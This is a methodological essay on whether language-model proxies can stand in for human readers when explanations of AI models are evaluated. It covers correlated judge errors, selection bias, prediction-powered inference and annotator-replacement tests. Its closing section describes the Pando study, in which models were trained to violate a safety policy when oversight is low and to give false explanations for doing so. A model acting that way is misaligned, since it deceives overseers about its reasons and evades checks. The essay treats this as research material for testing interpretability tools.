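Nobody seems to have measured how many odd senses explainers and simulators share, but several groups have measured how often language models make the same mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These shared errors distort grading when one model judges another, because the judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The judges in the study therefore overrated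 models weaker than themselves, especially related ones.

The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B judge free-form answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). For all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher scores than their accuracy explained.

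*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the task of reading explanations. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is roughly what a reader does when working out what an explanation implies. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so every error was a departure from typical human judgement. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the models were unanimous, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

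A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The human annotators were equivalent to 5.8. As the number of models grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

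Newer models from competing companies still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The correlation between the errors of leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, so a weaker reader gives a more independent check, though it also makes more mistakes. A panel that mixed leading and small models provided more independent information than the three leading models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5% against 93.3%).

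Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity alone helps so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models are each wrong on 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 6% of those claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.46 reduces this only to 5%, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 3%. Measurements on linear probes fit this pattern. For one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another kind, joint acceptance rose slightly.

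Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two fixed-answer models, Jev and Decider, alongside ordinary language models. The two types of judge agreed with each other more than either agreed with human labels.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without human labels by asking two models about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim. The six contradictions show that both models are wrong, but without labels the other four can't be distinguished from correct agreement. The same method could show that two simulated readers contradict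 themselves about what an explanation implies. It could not detect a misreading that both readers apply consistently, as they would if they shared an odd sense of a word.

### When the proxy knows more than the person

A proxy can also do better than people because it knows things that the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation settles a share k of the questions, and a reader answers the rest correctly at a rate g from general knowledge. The reader's accuracy is

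k + (1 − k) × g

A person who has to guess has a g of 0.5, and a well-informed proxy might have 0.9. The table gives their accuracies for two explanations of the same model.

| Reader | No explanation | Sparse explanation (k = 0.4) | Full explanation (k = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Proxy | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The proxy scores 24 points higher with the sparse explanation than people will, but its results also understate how much the explanation helps them. Its own accuracy rises by only four points, while a person's rises by 20. The proxy barely distinguishes the sparse explanation from the full one because it fills the gaps in both. The readers that solved the classification task themselves, in the experiments by Poché and colleagues, are an extreme case of this.

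Comparing a proxy's accuracy with and without the explanation removes the effect of what the proxy knew beforehand, but not of knowledge it can apply only after reading the explanation. If an explanation mentions "Joseon court records", a language model can infer that the text concerns Korea before the twentieth century, while many people can't. Suppose the proxy and a person both score 50% by guessing without the explanation. The phrase then lets the proxy work out the answers to 80% of the questions and the person 20%, and both guess on the rest. The proxy's accuracy rises by 40 percentage points and the person's by 10. Here the proxy overstates the person's gain instead of understating it, so a researcher can't correct for extra knowledge by always adjusting the gain in the same direction.

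One remedy is to tell the proxy what it is not supposed to know. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models playing survey respondents. The models rated obscure real things, such as psyllium husk, and invented ones with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". The prompt said that the respondent had never heard of the item. When asked, the simulated respondents always denied knowing the real items. But on a seven-point scale, they rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher than the invented counterparts. On questions about the documented hazards of household chemicals, they rated the real chemicals 0.57 points lower than the invented ones. The real names may have sounded slightly more or less appealing than the invented ones, and the study has no human ratings for comparison. Still, the results are a good reason not to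 rely on a proxy's report that it is ignoring something.

Language models that simulate schoolchildren can make too few mistakes. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average, while models told to act like pupils answered nearly all of them correctly. More capable models were worse imitators, and random guessing produced a distribution of scores closer to the pupils' than leading models did. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), which examines simulated pupils in conversation with human teachers, calls such lapses "competence leakage". A researcher who switches to a newer model because it reads explanations better may therefore get a less accurate stand-in for a person.

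### When researchers keep the best-scoring explanation

Errors that average out over many explanations can still matter if researchers generate several and keep the one with the highest score. That explanation is likely to be good, but its score is also likely to be too high.

Suppose ten explanations of the same activation differ in how much they help people, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the proxy's score adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If helpfulness and error are both normally distributed, the best of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.22, above the mean. Half of the variance in the scores is error, so on average half of that 0.22 is error too. If the explanations have an average helpfulness of 0.50, the top-scoring one will on average have a score of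 0.72 but a helpfulness of 0.61.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers this case:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal values as there are explanations to choose from. In the example, the overstatement is 0.5 × 0.14 × 1.54, or 0.11. Choosing from 100 explanations instead of ten would raise it to 0.18.

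Even if no individual score is biased, the option with the highest score tends to turn out worse than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. The effect is largest when the options are equally good. For three equal options, the disappointment is on average 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original table. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart.

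Hu and Tang measured the problem in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh questions when the set had 16 questions, and one to five points higher when it had 256. The formula does not describe this process exactly, because it assumes fresh questions in every round and the models reused the same ones.

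Selection is especially risky for explanations of network features because the scores are so noisy. The share of variation that van der Ben and colleagues traced to stable differences between features corresponds to h². For detection scores, that share was below a fifth when the sample of examples changed, so the top feature in one sample should keep less than a fifth of its lead over the average in the next. The ten or twenty best features in one sample overlapped with the best in another about as much as they would by chance.

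A proxy can have a respectable overall correlation with human judgement and still select badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts. When the judge chose the best of four responses to each prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given. Much of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two-thirds of the comparisons were ties. Under the normal model above, the share of the possible improvement that selection achieves equals the correlation within a prompt, so even without ties this judge would have achieved only about 27%. In a test with two candidates, asking the judge to compare them directly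 raised its share from 21% to 61%.

### Which errors more data removes

Researchers can collect more data by giving the proxy more test questions or by training it on more human examples. Each method affects different errors.

| Error | More test questions | More human examples in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise in a score | Shrinks | No effect |
| Word meanings estimated from too few transcripts | No effect | Shrinks |
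| Meanings the proxy cannot represent, such as word order in a bag of words | No effect | No effect |
| Misreadings shared with the explainer | No effect | Shrinks if people read the explainer's own phrases |
| Knowledge that people lack | No effect | Shrinks if the examples show what people fail to infer |
| Overstatement of the best-scoring explanation | Removes the part due to sampling noise | Reduces the part due to misreading |

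In the example with ten explanations, whether asking more questions reduces the overstatement depends on the source of the 0.1 error. If the error is all sampling noise, asking four times as many questions halves it, and the overstatement falls from 0.11 to 0.03. If the proxy consistently reads some explanations more generously than people do, the overstatement stays at 0.11 however many questions the researchers ask. Scoring the winning explanation again on fresh questions can show that it benefited from a lucky set of questions, but not that the proxy reads it too generously.

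A large automated test can therefore give a very precise answer that is wrong about people. An accuracy of 57% has a standard error of five percentage points with 100 questions and half a point with 10,000. But at an agreement rate of 0.77, the person's accuracy can still be up to 23 points higher or lower than the proxy's. Collecting more human answers makes the estimate of the agreement rate more precise but doesn't raise the rate itself. Recording who was right in each disagreement narrows the range. If the person alone was right on 14% of the questions and the proxy alone on 9%, the person's accuracy is exactly five points higher than the proxy's, even though the two disagree on 23% of the questions.

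## Checking a proxy against people

A bound based on an agreement rate assumes that the proxy agrees with people about new explanations as often as it did about old ones. To check this, researchers have to show people some of the explanations the proxy will grade.

### Testing the proxy on the job it will do

A model's agreement with people can vary a lot even within one task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared language models with people who scored photographs of skin lesions. All four models that could process images were acceptable substitutes for a person on questions about colour, such as whether a lesion had a bluish glow. They did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether it was asymmetrical.

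A check against people also applies only to the prompt the researchers used. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) examines a language-model judge that accepts or rejects answers after seeing a few graded examples. An unbalanced mix of accepted and rejected examples could raise the judge's scores but not lower them. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but its verdicts on individual answers were still unreliable. The study covered only one judge and recommends a new comparison with people for each kind of material.

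Easy cases can hide a proxy's failure on hard ones. Suppose a simulated reader predicts a classifier's answers from explanations. On 90 out of 100 questions, the explanation points to the common-sense answer, and the simulated reader agrees with people 95% of the time. On the other ten, the explanation points to a different answer. People follow the explanation, but the simulated reader usually gives the common-sense answer and agrees with them only 20% of the time. Overall agreement is 87.5%, although the simulated reader fails on the only questions that show whether it uses the explanation. Researchers should collect extra questions where the explanation goes against common sense and report the results on them separately, along with the score of a rule that ignores the explanations.

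An agreement rate also needs a human standard. In this invented example, a proxy and a person each pass or fail the same 200 explanations.

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy passes | 112 | 32 | 144 |
| Proxy fails | 10 | 46 | 56 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The proxy and the person agree on 158 explanations, or 79%. Two judges with these pass rates would agree on 55% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is 0.53. If two people agree on 80% of the same explanations, the proxy matches a person about as well as another person does. If two people agree on 95%, the proxy is missing something people share.

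Small studies can miss moderate agreement. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares automatic scores with people's ratings of 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more. It reasonably argues that a metric with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use anyway, but a correlation of 0.4 could easily go undetected.

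### Correcting many proxy scores with a few human ones

If the aim is to estimate an average, such as the share of explanations that people would pass, the proxy doesn't have to be accurate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure its error on a small sample with human labels and subtract that error from its average on a large sample:

estimate = proxy's average on the large sample − (proxy's average − people's average, both on the small sample)

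Suppose the proxy from the table passes 70% of another 10,000 explanations from the same source. On the 200 that people also read, the proxy passes 72% and people pass 61%. The estimated share of all 10,000 that people would pass is 0.70 − (0.72 − 0.61), or 59%.

The 95% margin of error depends on how much the proxy's error varies from one explanation to the next:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the error / n + variance of the proxy's scores / N)

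Here n is 200 and N is 10,000. The error is +1 on the 16% of explanations that only the proxy passes, −1 on the 5% that only people pass, and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.21 − 0.11², or 0.198. The variance of the proxy's scores is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The margin is therefore 6.2 points.

The 200 human labels alone would give 61% with a margin of 6.8 points, so adding the 10,000 proxy scores narrowed the margin only as much as about 35 more human labels would have. The proxy's scores alone would give 70% with a margin of 0.9 points, which is very precise but probably wrong. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows how misleading such precision can be. In its comparisons of translation systems, 95% intervals based on a language model's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, they contained it close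 to 95% of the time.

Running the proxy on a million explanations would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 comparisons with people. A more consistent proxy would reduce that uncertainty. If it wrongly passed 11% of explanations and never wrongly failed one, it would have the same bias, but the margin would fall to 4.4 points. If it wrongly passed 20% and wrongly failed 9%, the margin would be 7.4 points, wider than without the proxy.

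Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent that last outcome by giving the proxy a weight, λ. The estimate can then be written as

estimate = people's average + λ × (proxy's average on the large sample − proxy's average on the small sample)

The proxy passed 72% of the small sample but 70% of the large one, which suggests that people happened to read slightly better explanations than usual, so the estimate should be a little lower than 61%. The best λ is the covariance between the proxy's and people's scores, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the proxy's scores. It is near zero when the proxy's scores are almost uncorrelated with people's. In the example, λ is 0.59, the estimate is 59.8% and the margin is 5.7 points.

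A proxy reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between its scores and people's. A model that explains half of the variation halves the sample a study needs (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*). The next table applies this rule to the example, with a small adjustment because N is finite.

| Correlation with people | Margin with 200 human labels | Human labels needed for the same margin without a proxy |
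|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 points | 200 |
| 0.30 | 6.5 points | 220 |
| 0.55 (the example) | 5.7 points | 285 |
| 0.80 | 4.1 points | 540 |
| 0.90 | 3.1 points | 970 |

If a proxy only passes or fails explanations, and it passes 72% of them while people pass 61%, that difference alone limits its correlation with people's judgments to 0.78, which is too low to reach the last two rows.

Researchers comparing two explanation methods should apply both to the same inputs and correct the difference between their scores. In Gao, Sicilia and Shi's translation data, using different inputs for each system raised the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. When the inputs are shared, the proxy reduces the number of human labels needed only to the extent that it predicts which of two explanations people prefer. A proxy that only predicts which inputs are hard to explain won't help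 much.

Researchers can also choose which items people label. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) uses several proxies with different costs and collects more human labels where the chosen proxies leave the most uncertainty. It then reweights the results so that the oversampled items do not distort the average. The same reweighting lets a study include extra hard cases and still estimate an overall pass rate.

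The basic correction assumes that people read a random sample of the explanations and that nobody used their labels to build the proxy. A proxy trained on those 200 labels would match them better than it matches people in general. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) provides a version for researchers who need the same labels to train the proxy and to correct it. This version gives narrower confidence intervals than setting some labels aside for training.

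No version of the correction fixes the score of an individual explanation. The correction can estimate how many of 10,000 explanations people would pass, but selecting the best explanation or rewarding an explainer during training still relies on the proxy's uncorrected scores.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test addresses the case where a model's labels will stand on their own. It tests whether the model matches a group of people about as well as one of its members does:

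1. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. On each item, the model's score is the share of the remaining people who chose the model's label. The person set aside gets a score in the same way.
3. The researcher finds the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the person, and the share on which the person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count towards both.
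4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's share exceeds the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For ratings on a numerical scale, the score in the second step is based on the distance from the other people's ratings.

Suppose the model and one annotator tie on 70 of 100 items, the model is closer to the other annotators on 12, and the annotator is closer on 18. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.82 and the annotator's is 0.88. With an ε of 0.2, the model wins (p is about 0.006), even though the annotator was closer more often. With an ε of 0.1, it doesn't win (p is about 0.23).

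The allowance, ε, reflects the cost of human labels, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for online workers. Cost justifies accepting a slightly worse labeller, but it has no bearing on whether people would draw the same conclusions as the model from an explanation. A study of what people understand should therefore use a small ε, but not zero, because a model exactly as good as the annotator would then nearly always lose.

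On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt, none passed when comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could help a model pass by choosing weak annotators, so studies should report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for data in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. It compares agreement with and without the model's labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth, so if alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, it may fall to 0.56. The model passes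 if disagreement stays within this limit in at least 95% of the draws.

With step-by-step reasoning prompts, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). The figure rose to 47% when each model could use whichever prompt worked best, although trying several prompts on the same items also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, while none passed on several other datasets.

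The limit is loose when people hardly agree, and a model that answers at random can pass the test if people's alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Agreement about explanations may sometimes be lower than that. In the 2023 study of how people read explanations of a model's preferences between replies, two trained readers had a kappa of only 0.265.

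### When people disagree for good reasons

Low agreement may mean that annotators were careless or that an item has more than one reasonable reading. Suppose 60% of people think that "pizza and related food items" covers pasta and 40% think it doesn't. Two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A proxy that always gives the majority answer will agree with a random person 60% of the time, while one that gives each answer as often as people do will agree only 52%. The first proxy has the higher agreement rate, although the second represents people better and would show that the explanation is ambiguous.

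The alternative annotator test also rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge by their measure always gives the majority label. The measure suits tasks that need one label per item, but not studies of whether readers understand an explanation in the same way.

One remedy is to collect several human answers per item and compare whole distributions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses, among other measures, the KL divergence between people's ratings and a judge's. In the pizza example, the divergence is zero for the proxy that reproduces the split and infinite for the one that always gives the majority answer. Omar and colleagues suggest a stricter version of their test, which a model fails if it makes a panel either less or more consistent than people are.

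Averages over everyone can also hide a poor match with some groups. Omar and colleagues examined chatbot conversations rated for safety by people in 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the panels mixed all the raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A proxy for "people" may therefore be a proxy for whoever supplied most of the labels. If only interpretability researchers will read an explanation, their answers are the right standard, but an explanation meant for the public needs a broader sample.

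### Language models as substitute participants

These problems are more serious when language models replace the participants in a study, because the study may be about how people differ. In 49 of the 71 passes in Omar and colleagues' main experiment, replacing a person with a model raised the panel's agreement above that of people alone. This suits a researcher who wants clean labels, but in a simulated survey it would make the population look more uniform than it is. Telling a model whom to imitate does not reliably solve this either, because the personas that Rahman and colleagues gave their debate judges made the judges more accurate than the people they represented.

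The strongest case for substitution is that a single person is also an imperfect stand-in for people in general. Omar and colleagues could check this on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with known correct labels, where the average annotator was right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate, eight passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. So when a task has a right answer, a model that passes may be a better guide to it than one more annotator.

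Researchers can also use simulated participants without treating them as interchangeable with people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) uses prediction-powered inference to correct the average of simulated survey answers with a sample of real ones. This addresses much of Hullman and colleagues' objection that agreement in one setting cannot rule out bias in another. However, the study still needs enough human participants from every group it describes. If a group supplies 20 of 200 human answers and 61% of them are positive, those answers alone give a margin of error of 21 percentage points. A simulation whose answers have a correlation of 0.55 with the human ones would reduce that to about 18.

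Poché and colleagues propose using simulated users to choose which human studies to run. This still seems sensible for research on explanations, but a claim that people understand an explanation should be based on answers from people.

### Well-rated explanations and useful ones

A proxy can predict people's answers perfectly and still measure the wrong thing if researchers ask people the wrong question. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PASTA, a collection of human ratings and a model that predicts them. Twenty-four people gave 633,000 ratings to explanations of image classifiers. The explanations were heatmaps of the parts of an image that mattered, or lists of concepts. Raters judged, for instance, whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether they could trust it, and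 whether it was easy to understand.

The PASTA-score uses an existing image-and-text model to convert an explanation into a list of numbers, from which a small network predicts a rating from 1 to 5. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested it on images and explanation methods that were not in the training set, which is a good check that the score works on new methods. The score did best on the first two questions and worse on some others, where raters agreed less. It was trained on the most common of five ratings for each explanation, so it doesn't represent disagreement among the 24 raters or among other people.

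Kazmierczak and colleagues then used the score in place of people, for example to pick the best-rated of several explanations for each image. The score they used predicts whether an explanation matches the rater's own. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a watermark that many horse photographs share. A faithful heatmap would highlight the watermark, but a person who identifies horses by their shape would rate it poorly, so choosing by rating would replace it with a heatmap that highlights the horse. To guard against this, Kazmierczak and colleagues recommend using the score alongside measures of faithfulness to the classifier.

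High ratings do not guarantee that an explanation helps anyone either. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of why a model had predicted a certain level of electricity use for a household in a given week. The method used to produce them had generated explanations that scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. Across five tasks, the explanations made readers more confident but not more accurate, and meaningless text had a similar effect on confidence. On a task about unusual inputs, the explanations made readers worse at noticing that a prediction was unreliable.

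In one task, readers estimated how far off a prediction was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the numerical data alone and 39.2% when they also had the explanation. The uncertainty is wide enough that the explanation could have moderately helped or hurt. The numerical data didn't significantly improve accuracy either, so the task may have been too hard for any explanation to help.

The readers were also language models, so the study relies on the kind of proxy that needs checking. Its conclusion is still plausible for people. Hase and Bansal's participants gave ratings that didn't predict which explanations helped them, and Hong and Roth's volunteers became more confident but hardly more accurate. Researchers who want a proxy for usefulness should fit it to people's performance on a task rather than to their ratings.

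### When people and the proxy are both wrong

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the human annotators. Any check against people has this limit, because people may believe a fluent but false explanation and so make the same error as the proxy.

One way to catch such errors is to train a target model to follow a known rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to violate a safety policy. Each input had ten fields, and each model's rule used one to four of them. Some models also learned to explain their decisions honestly, some learned to give false explanations, and the rest did not learn to explain them.

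In one example, a model violates the policy because oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Its false explanation is that the user is unauthorised, the request is complex and the user's trust score is low. This sounds at least as sensible as the truth, so a reader could approve of it without noticing that all three reasons are wrong. Zhong and colleagues know they are wrong because they planted the rule.

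In the test, GPT-5.1 received ten of a target model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 used this rule to predict the target model's other decisions. The table gives the share of correct predictions, grouped by what the target model had learned to say about itself.

| Information besides the ten decisions | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
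|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Honest explanations helped most. False ones lowered accuracy by about two points, which is within the margin of error, but they led the reader to name the false reasons more often than chance. RelP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a decision, helped in all three cases. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and a method for tracing circuits did not reliably help.

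Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail on such simple rules are unlikely to succeed on real hidden objectives. This is reasonable but not certain, because the autoencoders came from an existing collection. They had not been trained on the models with planted rules and may have lacked features for them. It is even less safe to infer that a tool which recovers planted rules will also recover rules that a model acquired in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues' tools had helped to find planted secrets elsewhere, but they did not help readers predict naturally occurring behaviour.

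Researchers can test explanations of behaviour that nobody planted by changing the model's circumstances, as Denamganaï did by running models with and without a hint. If the explanation is that a model acted because logging was off, they can turn logging on and see whether the decision changes, which doesn't depend on what any reader believed.

Somebody still has to decide what the explanation predicts, and a proxy's prediction may differ from the one people would make. Having people write down their predictions before the experiment tests both how they read the explanation and whether it is true. Pando used language models as readers, so it does not show how often people would believe the false explanations. Pando's planted rules would make that fairly easy to find out.
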